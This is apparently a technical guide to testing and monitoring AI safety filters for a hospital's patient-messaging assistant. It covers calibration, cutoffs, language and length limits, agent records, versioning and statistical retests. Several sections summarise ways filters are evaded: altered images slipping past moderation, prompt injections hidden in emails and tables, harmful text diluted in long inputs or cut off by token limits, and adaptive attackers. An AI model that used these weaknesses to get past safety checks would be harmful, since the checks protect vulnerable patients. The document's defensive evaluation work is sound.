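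### What Safety-Flag found

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of calibration in safety filtering. Hu took about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven public collections and used them to test six general models and four specialized filters, with three more models as reference points.

The models made very different errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. All six general models were overconfident. The specialized filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

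Hu corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which is unrelated to the temperature setting that controls randomness. The method divides the logarithm of a score's odds by a constant. The constant was 2.7 for OLMo, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.85, and 9.0 for Llama, which turns the same score into about 0.63. Hu chose each constant using half of the items and tested it on the other half, where calibration error fell to between about a sixth and a third of its original size.

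Temperature scaling doesn't make a filter detect more. It keeps all items in the same order and leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, so a cutoff of 0.50 flags the same messages as before, as does any other cutoff once it is converted to the new scale. It also can't correct for a different base rate, which requires shifting all the scores up or down. The hospital would therefore need its own data even if the vendor had already applied temperature scaling.

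Hu also shows that the best model depends on the base rate and on how bad a missed message is relative to a false alarm. At the hospital's base rate, OLMo would be a better choice than Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six general models, unless a missed message counted for at least 39 false alarms. At three minutes each, 39 false alarms would take about two hours of a nurse's time. Most hospitals would surely consider a missed suicidal message worse than that, so they should prefer Qwen despite its extra false alarms.

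### Setting the cutoff on one portion and testing it on another

The hospital sets its cutoff on the working portion of its labelled messages. Suppose that portion has 200 self-harm messages and 2,000 harmless ones, and the filter gives these results:

| Cutoff | Self-harm messages detected | False alarms | Expected flags a week: correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 (100%) | 110 (5.5%) | 100 / 1,095 |
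| 0.50 (vendor's default) | 194 (97%) | 56 (2.8%) | 97 / 557 |
| 0.60 | 190 (95%) | 20 (1.0%) | 95 / 199 |
| 0.75 | 178 (89%) | 8 (0.4%) | 89 / 80 |

The hospital requires at least 90% detection and at most 2% false alarms. The default cutoff produces too many false alarms, and a cutoff of 0.75 misses too many messages. A cutoff of 0.60 meets both requirements and leaves some room for worse results on new messages.

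*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two automatic ways to choose a cutoff, and neither suits the hospital. One maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (the Youden index). The other sets the cutoff at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that no known item is missed. Both would choose 0.30 from the four cutoffs in the table. Compared with 0.60, that would catch five more self-harm messages a week but add nearly 900 false alarms. The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms, but at the hospital a point of detection is one message a week and a point of false alarms is 199. With the second method, a single unusual message can determine the cutoff.

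If self-harm messages are scarce, the hospital can set the cutoff using harmless messages alone, choosing the score that about 1% of them exceed. It can then save most of its self-harm messages for the final test.

After choosing a cutoff of 0.60, the hospital runs the repeatability test on messages that score close to 0.60, then runs the filter on the sealed portion for the final result. If the filter fails on the sealed portion, the hospital would need a new one to test 0.55, because trying 0.55 on the same messages would mean using them to choose the cutoff.

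*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes a more formal method. The method lists possible cutoffs using one part of the data, then tests them in a fixed order on another part, with an exact limit on the chance of approving a bad cutoff. Showing an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence requires at least 45 items selected by the cutoff, even if none of them is an error.

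Changing the cutoff counts as a modification, so the hospital is now establishing the filter's performance rather than verifying the vendor's claim. It would have to choose a cutoff again if the vendor replaced the model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when to offer a user help. The cutoff needed for a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold among them, so a cutoff chosen for one model could be badly wrong for its replacement.

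## Which languages, subjects and formats the filter can handle

If the filter passes the hospital group's test, the result applies only to messages like those tested. Similarly, CMS lets laboratories report only results within the range they have verified, so when a sample reads above that range, a laboratory commonly dilutes it and runs it again.

A filter has no single scale from low to high. Its verified range is a list of conditions under which the deployer has shown that it works. The hospital's list might start like this:

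| Condition | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Language and dialect** | English | Spanish, or a mixture of the two |
| **Subject** | Self-harm | Abuse, psychosis, eating disorders |
| **Message length** | Up to 250 words | Longer messages |
| **Conversation length** | Single messages | Risk that shows only over several messages |
| **Images** | None | Photographs and screenshots |
| **Agents' actions** | None | Booking appointments, ordering repeat prescriptions |

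### Language and dialect

The clearest way to measure how language affects a filter is to give it the same item in two languages. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEA-SafeguardBench* for seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Tamil. Their collection has 21,640 prompts and answers, and each item in a local language has an English version. For the general part, the team machine-translated 600 items from existing English safety collections, and native speakers corrected the translations. For another part, native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local topics such as festivals and landmarks.

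The study tested four commercial services on prompts. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, the measure that OpenAI publishes for its own filter, multiplied by 100:

| Service | General: English | General: local languages | Local topics: English | Local topics: local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 75.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
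| OpenAI's moderation service | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 76.6 |

Every service scored 5 to 12 points worse in the local languages. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages across all the models in the study. These scores don't show how many Thai messages a filter would miss at its usual cutoff, and a cutoff that suits English may not suit Thai.

The collection also includes requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos. Scores on these prompts were about 36 points lower than on the general ones, in English as well as in the local languages, so the main difficulty seems to be cultural knowledge. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the study counted "sensitive" prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones, and this measure falls when harmful items are rarer. But the study counted sensitive answers as harmful, and scores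 on answers still fell by 21 points.

None of this shows how well a filter handles Spanish. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' own safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English and that the gap depends on the type of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) proposes that some failures occur only with a particular prompt in a particular language. If so, a filter with a small average gap could still miss a few dangerous phrases in Spanish that it catches in other languages.

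PolyGuardPrompts is one public source of Spanish items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes it as roughly 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages, many translated from English. As with other public collections, the hospital could use these items for practice but not for the pass-or-fail result. The hospital's own Spanish set should reflect where its patients come from, since idioms for despair differ between, say, Mexico and Puerto Rico.

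### Professional subjects

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, tested filters on 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. These are the F1 scores for prompts, as percentages:

| Filter | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
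| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| ExpGuard, the study's own filter | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

OpenAI's service caught almost none of the harmful prompts, mostly because its policy differs from the study's. The study's 13 types of harm include fraud and unqualified professional advice, which a filter for hate, violence and self-harm isn't meant to flag. Some labels are also debatable. For example, one prompt labeled harmful asks how to make a risk-free profit by betting on both sides of an event, which according to the paper isn't always illegal. Three language models supplied the labels, and people with professional experience checked only the financial ones. The medical results, which matter most to a hospital, therefore rest on less reliable labels.

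Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the hospital's in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. Most of them work for Verily, a health technology company, and they compared its filter for mental health crises with two general filters. Language models wrote 1,800 messages for Verily's test set, half of them about crises, and two clinicians labelled them. The study also used 794 mental health messages from a public NVIDIA collection, after clinicians relabelled them.

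| Filter | Verily's messages: detection / false alarms | NVIDIA's messages: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% / 0.8% | 98.2% / 14.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41.9% / 0.1% | 88.2% / 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's filter | 75.9% / 24.4% | 90.7% / 11.4% |

The detection rate of OpenAI's service differed more than twofold between Verily's messages and NVIDIA's. Verily's messages cover crises including neglect, psychosis, substance misuse and eating disorders, while NVIDIA's cover only suicide and self-harm. On Verily's messages, the service's detection rate ranged from about 10% to 92% depending on the type of crisis. A hospital that wants to detect "mental health crises" should therefore name each type in its verified range and test it separately.

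The false alarms probably differ because the two sets contain different kinds of harmless messages. Verily's are about appointments, bills and test results, like the messages in a hospital's inbox, while NVIDIA's come from a collection about suicide and self-harm. All the messages in Verily's set are simulated, and 91% of its crisis messages state the risk directly. Indirect wording can be harder to detect. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, an open filter for suicide-related text had an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded ones.

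### Long messages and long conversations

A filter that recognizes a sentence on its own may miss it in a long text. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short labelled items from 17 safety collections and surrounded each with harmless passages from Wikipedia, up to a total of about 33,000 words. They tested 15 versions of publicly available filters, counting strict and loose modes separately. These are the detection rates:

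| Filter | 256 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 33,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| **Average of all 15** | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 23.0% |

Few patients write 4,000 words, but some write 1,000. At that length, Llama Guard 3 already missed more than a quarter of the harmful items. False-alarm rates hardly changed on average.

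When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful item, detection fell by 18 points instead of 51, so the main problem is the small share of harmful text rather than the length. Surrounding the items with ordinary, real conversations had the same effect as using Wikipedia text, and six filters' average detection rate fell from 69% at 256 words to 44% at about 2,000. A patient's long message may be easier to detect than these constructed texts because a despairing writer often gives more than one hint.

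Some filters process only the first part of a long input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a filter designed for at most 256 tokens. In one test, the question and answer that the filter had to judge came after a long passage. The limit cut them off in over 60% of inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens and in every longer input. The hospital can check for this by testing the same sentence at the beginning, middle and end of a long message.

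*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) points out that risk can build up over a long conversation in ways a single message can't show, and that clinicians don't always agree on what the assistant should do. For *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), ten psychologists played patients in chats with a model, and three others labelled each patient message after reading everything before it. They found risk in 3.7% of the 1,134 messages, but 25.4% of the 67 conversations contained at least one such message.

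The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the hospital counts messages or conversations. These conversations had about 17 patient messages each. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 16% of harmless conversations of that length. The hospital should report results for messages and conversations separately.

### Images

Patients may send photographs, and test results on text don't show how well a filter handles them. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested image moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026). They used only images that a service had already flagged and altered them in simple ways that left the content recognizable, so any miss came from the alteration and not from a disagreement about labels.

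After a fixed alteration, under 1% to 44% of pornographic images passed, depending on the service and the alteration. The researchers then tested OpenAI's service on more kinds of image. The alteration that got 8% of pornographic images through got 35% of the flagged images through in a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm content. Of these three types, self-harm images passed most often after being altered.

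The study did not measure false alarms, which could be a serious problem for a hospital. A photograph of a surgical wound is harmless there, but a filter may classify it as violence or self-harm.

### Records of an agent's actions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading files, sending messages or running programs. Its record is a log of commands and results, and each step may look harmless even when the whole sequence is not. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *BraveGuard*, had an agent carry out risky tasks and ran several filters on the records. The percentages they report for an agent that used GPT-5.5 correspond to these counts:

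| Filter | Unsafe records flagged, of 195 | Safe records flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7 | 4 |
| AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B, trained on agents' records | 115 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 166 | 39 |
| BraveGuard version of Llama Guard | 181 | 32 |

Qwen3Guard-8B, which does well on plainly harmful chat messages, missed nearly all the unsafe agent records. When the agent ran on three other models, Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 3 still caught no more than 7% of unsafe records. The filter that Feng and colleagues trained caught 93%, but it also flagged almost half of the safe records. The safe records probably came from the same risky tasks as the unsafe ones, so the filter might raise fewer false alarms on routine work.

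*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly sharp drop in performance. On three collections of complete agent records, three chat filters had average F1 scores of 16 to 33, compared with 83 for the researchers' own filter. On single actions, the chat filters scored 0 to 26 on one collection but 77 to 82 on another, probably because the first contains agents misled by hidden instructions, while the second contains openly harmful requests, which look more like chat. Both studies favour their developers' products, but a filter that catches two unsafe records out of 195 is useless for the job regardless of who tested it.

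A filter that catches hidden instructions in one document format can miss them in another. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a test by Mozilla.ai, ran ten filters on instructions hidden in emails and in tables. A filter called Sentinel caught 82% of the instructions in emails but 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard caught 96% and 94%. The harmless items in the test were ordinary prompts, so it can't show how often either filter would flag a harmless email or table.

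The hospital's assistant only writes messages. If the group later lets it book appointments or order repeat prescriptions, the group will need a new test for those actions.

### Changing one condition at a time

Six conditions with three settings each would give 729 combinations. The hospital can instead start from a standard case, a short English message, and change one condition at a time, which takes only 12 changes:

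1. Take self-harm messages from the working portion of the test set that the filter catches.
2. Change one thing about each. A bilingual nurse might translate it, or add harmless text from other messages until it reaches 1,000 words.
3. Have a clinician who hasn't seen the original confirm that the new version still needs attention.
4. Submit both versions and count how many of the new ones the filter misses. Resubmitting the originals shows how many verdicts change by chance.

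Because the filter catches the originals, most of the losses must come from the change. The method is therefore an easy way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure the detection rate under the new condition. If a filter detects 95% of English messages and still catches 95% of those after translation, it detects at least 90% of all the translated messages. That figure may not hold for patients who write in Spanish, who may word things quite differently from a translator.

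As with types of harm, each condition needs its own minimum. If the filter detects only 70% of the 13 Spanish self-harm messages in a typical week and 95% of the other 87, its overall rate is still 92%. A miss is as dangerous for a Spanish-speaking patient as for anyone else, so the group sets the same 90% minimum for every condition.

The organization then uses most of its test items on the languages, subjects and formats with heavy traffic. The full tests use the sample sizes calculated earlier for showing detection above 90%. The smaller screening tests show only whether the filter keeps more than 85% of its detections after a change.

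| Condition | Messages a week | About self-harm | Screening test | Full test on patients' own messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, up to 250 words | 16,800 | 84 | None | 179, up to 11 misses |
| Spanish, up to 250 words | 2,600 | 13 | 59 translations, up to 4 losses | 179, up to 11 misses |
| Either language, over 250 words | 600 | 3 | 59 lengthened messages, up to 4 losses | 76, up to 3 misses |

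Each full test also needs about 1,000 harmless messages of the same kind. The group receives only a handful of messages in other languages, so it doesn't test those languages and treats them as outside the filter's range. It would still test a rare language, subject or format if missing a harmful message there would be especially dangerous.

Suppose the filter catches 56 of the 59 Spanish translations and passes the screening test. The group then searches a year of Spanish messages, which should include roughly 680 about self-harm, and tests the filter on 179 of those. The filter misses 16 and fails, so Spanish stays outside the verified range. The translations were easier to catch than the messages patients write.

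**Long messages.** The filter catches only 41 of the 59 lengthened messages, so it fails the screening test. The group then tries splitting each message into pieces of up to 250 words and flagging the whole message if the filter flags any piece. In the study by Chen and colleagues, splitting long texts raised six filters' average F1 score from 65 to 82, though it helped little when a filter already handled long texts well.

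With splitting, the hospital's filter catches 57 of the 59. But a message split into four pieces has four chances of a false alarm, so a rate of 1% per piece becomes about 4% per message. This exceeds the hospital's 2% limit, though on 600 messages a week it adds only about 18 false alarms. The group could reasonably allow a higher rate for long messages if it decides this before the full test.

The group collects three long self-harm messages a week, so it needs about 25 weeks to collect 76. The smaller test would also pass a filter that truly detects 95% only about 47% of the time. Until the group has all 76 messages, nurses read every long message, which takes ten hours a week at a minute each. Their verdicts provide the labels for the full test.

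Changing one condition at a time can't reveal problems that appear only in combination. The filter might handle Spanish messages and long messages but fail on long Spanish messages. The group should test the few combinations that are common or dangerous and treat the rest as unverified.

### People who try to get past the filter

All these tests measure ordinary use with items chosen in advance, but an attacker can choose each attempt after seeing the result of the last and needs only one success. If a filter stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 60. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks one may block many similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

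The two kinds of result differed widely in the image study. Fixed alterations got between 1% and 8% of pornographic images past OpenAI's service. When Alecci and colleagues tried each of four other alterations at increasing strengths, between 86% and 100% of the images passed at least once. These tests set no limit on damage to the images, so some that passed may have been too degraded to matter. With a limit on how much the image could change, one alteration still got about 30% of the images through.

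A larger fixed test set would give a more precise error rate for the same kinds of item, but it still couldn't establish an upper limit on what a persistent attacker can achieve. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully cover attackers who adapt.

A time-limited test by experts provides a different kind of evidence, namely how much effort it takes to get past the filter. The hospital might give two specialists an ordinary patient account and three days. Their report should state:

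- their skills, and what access and information they had;
- what they tried to make the assistant do;
- how many hours and attempts they needed for the first success;
- whether they could repeat it.

A success proves that an attacker can do at least that much. If the specialists fail, the hospital knows only that two people with those skills and that access didn't succeed in three days. The time to the first success is still useful for comparisons. If it rises from two hours with one version of the filter to twenty with the next, the filter has probably improved. The group should share the details only with the vendor and the staff who need them.

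Alecci and colleagues recommend combining several checks rather than relying on a moderation service alone, with human review for uncertain or high-risk cases. The hospital can also have the filter send flagged messages to a nurse without telling the sender, so that an attacker learns less from each attempt. Several flags from one account in a short time should also alert staff, because the sender may be testing the filter or in danger.

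### What to do outside the verified range

The hospital needs software in front of the filter that checks each message's language, length and attachments. The filter's own score is a poor substitute for this check. The three models that Tasawong and colleagues examined often scored ambiguous items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, instead of giving them the middling scores the researchers expected. A filter may give equally extreme scores to messages in a language it handles badly.

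The group can then choose among four responses:

| Response | When it makes sense | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| **Block** | A refusal does little harm and the user has another way to get help | The assistant declines photographs and gives a phone number |
| **Route to a person** | Volume is low or a miss would be severe | Nurses read all long messages |
| **Use another filter** | The deployer has verified it for that condition | A filter that has passed the Spanish test |
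| **Withdraw the service** | No other response is safe or affordable | The assistant doesn't book appointments |

For Spanish, bilingual nurses could read all 2,600 messages in about 14 hours a week at 20 seconds each. If that is too much, the group could add a second filter. It should check every Spanish message, because the hospital's current filter misses too many of them, and a flag from either filter should send the message to a nurse. Ash, the mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues studied, uses a different arrangement, in which a slower language model checks only what a classifier flags. That classifier is tuned to catch nearly everything, and the language model reduces false alarms but can't recover a message the classifier missed.

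Withdrawing the assistant from Spanish-speaking patients would prevent its mistakes but give those patients worse service than everyone else. If the group does this, their messages should go straight to staff, with no added delay. Messages the software can't classify, such as those that switch between English and Spanish, should also go to a person.

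## Checking the filter after it goes live

The hospital group's test results describe the filter as it was during testing. After the filter goes live, the vendor may replace the model, staff may change a setting, and patients may start writing about new topics.

### Routine checks in laboratories

Laboratories check their tests in two main ways after they start using them. The first is to run controls, which are samples with known results. The eCFR's *Analytic Systems* requires laboratories to handle controls the same way as patients' samples and to get acceptable control results before reporting patient results. If a control fails, the laboratory must also review every patient result since the last control that passed.

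The second is calibration verification, under section 493.1255. The laboratory measures samples with known values at the bottom, middle and top of the test's range at least every six months, and also after a complete change of reagents, after major maintenance, and when controls drift for reasons it can't find. The regulation sets no pass mark. Westgard (2016), in *Calibration Verification*, writes that "the laboratory is free to do whatever it wants", but recommends a limit based on how much error is acceptable in clinical use.

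For a filter, the equivalents are a control set that the hospital runs every day and a full retest every six months or after specified changes. Nurses also need to read samples of real traffic between retests, because controls can't show how patients' language is changing.

### The daily control set

The hospital can reuse the 20 clear and 20 near-cutoff messages from its repeatability test as controls. Software can submit all 40 every morning and compare the results with the earlier ones.

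The clear messages show whether the filter is working at all. If the filter randomly gives a wrong verdict 0.1% of the time, it will get at least one of the 20 clear messages wrong on about seven days a year, so staff should resubmit a single failed message before acting. Two wrong verdicts on the same day would happen by chance only about once in 15 years.

Smaller changes show up sooner in the scores of the near-cutoff messages. Suppose the average score of those 20 messages is 0.60 in the first month and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.01. The hospital investigates if the average leaves the range from 0.57 to 0.63, which would happen by chance about once a year. A sudden fall to 0.55 would suggest that the vendor has changed something and that more self-harm messages now score below the cutoff.

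The controls should go through the whole patient assistant, from a test account to the nurses' queue. Klymok (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum that an AI agent kept replying as normal after they saved a content filter for it and tried to trigger every category. A control sent through the assistant would catch a fault like that on the first day, while one sent straight to the filter might not.

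The interval between controls determines how many messages staff must review after a failure. With daily controls, they may have to review up to about 2,900 messages, which would take one reader 16 hours. With weekly controls, they may have to review up to 20,000, which would take 111 hours. Laboratories run blood gas controls every eight hours of testing. The hospital can easily run controls more often by having software send one plainly worded self-harm message every hour. If the filter then stops working completely, staff will have about 120 messages to review.

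Passing the control set doesn't show that the detection rate is still 95%. The set is small, its wording never changes, and a vendor that hosts the filter receives the same messages every day and could train on them.

### Samples of real traffic

Nurses read every flagged message anyway, so the hospital can count correct and false flags each week without extra work. If the vendor's figures are right, it should see about 95 correct flags and 199 false ones a week, and chance alone would be unlikely to push the false flags above about 240.

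The number of correct flags varies more in relative terms, so a four-week total is more useful. The expected total is 380, and a total below about 320 would be a warning. It could mean that the detection rate has fallen to around 80% or that fewer patients wrote about self-harm that month, and finding out which requires a retest.

To find what the filter missed, someone has to read messages it did not flag. Similarly, in laboratories that screen cervical smears, a qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that the first reader judged negative, including both random cases and patients at higher risk. For the hospital, 10% would be nearly 2,000 messages a week, which would take 11 hours to read.

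Reading a random 230 a week is more manageable and adds up to about 3,000 a quarter, or 12,000 a year. If the filter misses five a week, the nurses could expect to find three misses over the year. Finding three would put the upper limit at about 13 misses a week.

The hospital can copy the rule on higher-risk patients by adding to its weekly sample 100 messages that the filter cleared but a second model marked as possible self-harm. Staff should count these separately, because they aren't a random sample. Reviewing both samples takes just under two hours a week.

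### Events that call for a retest

| Event | What may change | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| New filter version or new model inside the filter | Scores and errors, so the old cutoff may no longer fit | Compares both versions on the same messages, then repeats the repeatability test |
| Changed cutoff or mode | The balance between misses and false alarms | Tests the new setting on sealed messages |
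| Changed policy text, for a filter that follows written instructions | The definition of harm | Checks that its labels still match the policy, then runs the full test |
| New model behind the assistant | The wording of the assistant's answers | Retests the output filter, if it has one |
| New users, languages, subjects or formats | The kind of message | Tests the new condition separately |
| Changed software around the filter | Whether messages arrive whole, translated or at all | Sends controls in each language and length |
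| Unexplained drift in the control set | Unknown | Runs the full test |

A change in how a filter handles languages is easy to overlook. In February 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google made such a change to its Model Armor filter. Until then, the filter skipped a message if it detected a different language from the one the customer had specified. Now it uses the specified language. If a customer labelled all its traffic as English, the filter would previously have skipped its Spanish messages and would now evaluate them as English.

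After a software change, staff can retest the filter in minutes by rerunning stored messages that are already labeled. Retesting for new users or languages takes much longer because staff must first collect and label new messages.

### How vendors version their filters

The vendor determines whether the hospital can test a new version before it reaches patients. Google introduced selectable versions of Model Armor in May 2026. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* recommends fixing a numbered version in critical systems. Customers can instead follow an alias, a label that Google moves from one version to the next. The "Latest" alias is meant for trying new versions before production. Despite its name, "Stable" also brings in new models automatically once they have passed Google's validation.

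On 18 September, Google Cloud made version 4 the default for "Latest" and moved "Stable" to version 3 in most regions. In South Korea, "Stable" remained on version 1. An organization with services in several regions could therefore use the same setting everywhere and get different versions of the filter.

A filter can change while its version number stays the same. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists improvements to version 4 on 12 November, eight weeks after its release, without a new version number. It also lists a July upgrade to the filter for hate speech and dangerous content under version 3, which dates from May. A customer that has pinned its filter to one version should still run daily controls.

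OpenAI offers a dated version of its moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, as well as a "latest" alias. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* says that staying on a dated version keeps performance and behaviour consistent. A dated version is the simplest arrangement for a deployer to verify, provided its software uses the dated name.

Customers create the versions of Amazon's filter, and AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* describes a version as a snapshot of the customer's configuration. That protects against a colleague accidentally changing a setting, but not against AWS updating the underlying models. Customers have some control over larger upgrades because they can choose between an established "Classic" tier and a newer "Standard" tier. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends moving to the newer tier in phases, starting with less critical work, and gives untested thresholds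 as a reason to delay the move for one kind of check. A newer interface, which only detects problems and leaves the response to the customer, has "no versions to manage", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). This saves developers work but gives them no version number to record.

Customers may also find out about a change only from its effects. In the thread *Updates to content filtering?*, Donoher (2025) described a service that sent incident reports to a model through Microsoft's Azure. The reports described injuries, and the self-harm filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although Donoher had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. Microsoft did not confirm a change in the thread, but a volunteer moderator replied that the company publishes no changelog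 for the filter and doesn't always announce updates.

Lakera publishes dated notes for numbered releases of its software. Its *Container version* (2026) announces a release with a retrained prompt injection model, a content moderation update based on customer feedback, and fixes for security flaws. A customer that stays on an old release to keep its test results valid also keeps the old flaws, so it should stay only as long as it needs to test the new release.

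Vendors can also withdraw a filter. Google's Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also criticizes the earlier practice of updating Perspective's model without version numbers or disclosure. The hospital should keep its labelled messages in a form that works with any filter, so that it can test a replacement quickly.

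### Comparing two versions with McNemar's test

Suppose the vendor releases version 3.3. The hospital runs it and the current version, 3.2, on the same 179 self-harm messages:

| | Version 3.3 catches | Version 3.3 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 3.2 catches** | 159 | 12 | 171 |
| **Version 3.2 misses** | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | 162 | 17 | 179 |

McNemar's test is a standard method for comparing two yes-or-no results on the same items. It ignores the 164 messages on which the versions agree and uses only the 15 on which they differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those 15 would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The chance that three or fewer would favour version 3.3 is:

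(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 = 0.0176

Doubling this probability accounts for an equally lopsided result in the other direction and gives the exact two-sided p-value, about 0.035. The spreadsheet formula is 2*BINOM.DIST(3, 15, 0.5, TRUE).

The p-value is below the usual 5% limit, so it is reasonable evidence that version 3.3 detects less. Version 3.3 detected 90.5% of these messages, compared with 95.5% for version 3.2, which would mean about five more missed messages a week. An ordinary comparison of the rates, which treats the two results as coming from different sets of messages, would have given a p-value of about 0.06. It is less sensitive because it ignores the fact that both versions were tested on the same messages.

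The hospital runs a separate comparison on 2,000 harmless messages. Suppose the new version clears 14 that the old one flagged and flags two that the old one cleared. False alarms fall from 20 to eight, with a p-value of 0.004. The vendor could truthfully announce fewer false alarms, as Google did when it released version 4 of Model Armor. At the hospital, the change would save about six hours of nursing time a week but lead to those five extra misses.

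A new version should meet the original pass mark as well as show no clear loss against the old one, because McNemar's test can't show whether a version is good enough. If version 3.3 newly missed eight messages and newly caught three, the test would show no clear difference (p = 0.23). But the new version would miss 13 messages in total, and the hospital's pass mark allows only 11.

As with the original test set, the messages must not be drawn from those that either version flagged, or every difference would count against the other version. Messages the hospital reported to the vendor as errors are also unsuitable, because the vendor may have trained the new version on them. Random changes of verdict on identical text add noise but favour neither version.

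If the vendor has already removed the old version, the hospital can use the verdicts it stored from the last test. For a planned upgrade, it can also run the new version in log-only mode beside the old one and have nurses read the messages that get different verdicts from the two versions.

### Traffic that nobody may read

These checks depend on nurses being allowed to read messages. Some services promise users that no person will read their messages, and some AI platforms keep no copies. The deployer then sees what the filter decides but can't tell whether the decision was right.

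CorrectGuard, the Microsoft method that Faulkner and colleagues published in 2026, uses a second model to estimate this. It works in five steps:

1. Researchers collect public items with labels that show whether a filter should flag them.
2. They run the filter on every item and record whether each verdict matches the label.
3. They train a second model on these records, or show it ten examples. It learns to predict from the text and the verdict whether the verdict is right.
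4. They test the second model on a dataset that it has not seen, and repeat this with each dataset in turn.
5. In live use, the second model scores each verdict. The deployer accepts those with high scores and sends the rest to a stronger automated check, if its privacy rules allow that.

The study used about 46,500 items from 13 datasets:

| Type of text | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench |
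| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak |
| Indirect prompt injections | BIPIA, BIPIA-code, Spikee, InjecAgent |
| Attempts to extract information | LLMail |
| Mixed | Safeguard, Deepset, Gandalf, PIGuard |
| Harmless | OpenOrca |

Anyone who assumed that every verdict was right would be correct as often as the filter itself. The second model has to beat that figure to be useful. These are the best results for each filter, averaged over the unseen datasets:

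| Filter | Filter's verdicts that were right | Second model's judgements that were right | Datasets with an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

The largest gain, just over 25 points, was for the weakest filter. With Qwen3Guard-8B, the second model helped on fewer than half of the unseen datasets. The second model in all three of these results was GPT-5.4, a large general model. Smaller models trained for the task did worse, and one of them, based on Llama, was slightly worse than trusting the filter alone in two of the three cases.

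A model such as GPT-5.4 that has the filter's verdict and can determine whether it is right can also determine whether the text is harmful. The model is in effect a second, larger filter, and somebody needs to verify it too.

It also has to read the text, which some privacy rules forbid even for software. For those cases, the researchers removed personal details, converted each text to a string of 3,072 ones and zeros, and added random errors. A small classifier that used only these strings and the filter's verdicts changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 points, so there is not yet a good method for text that software may not read.

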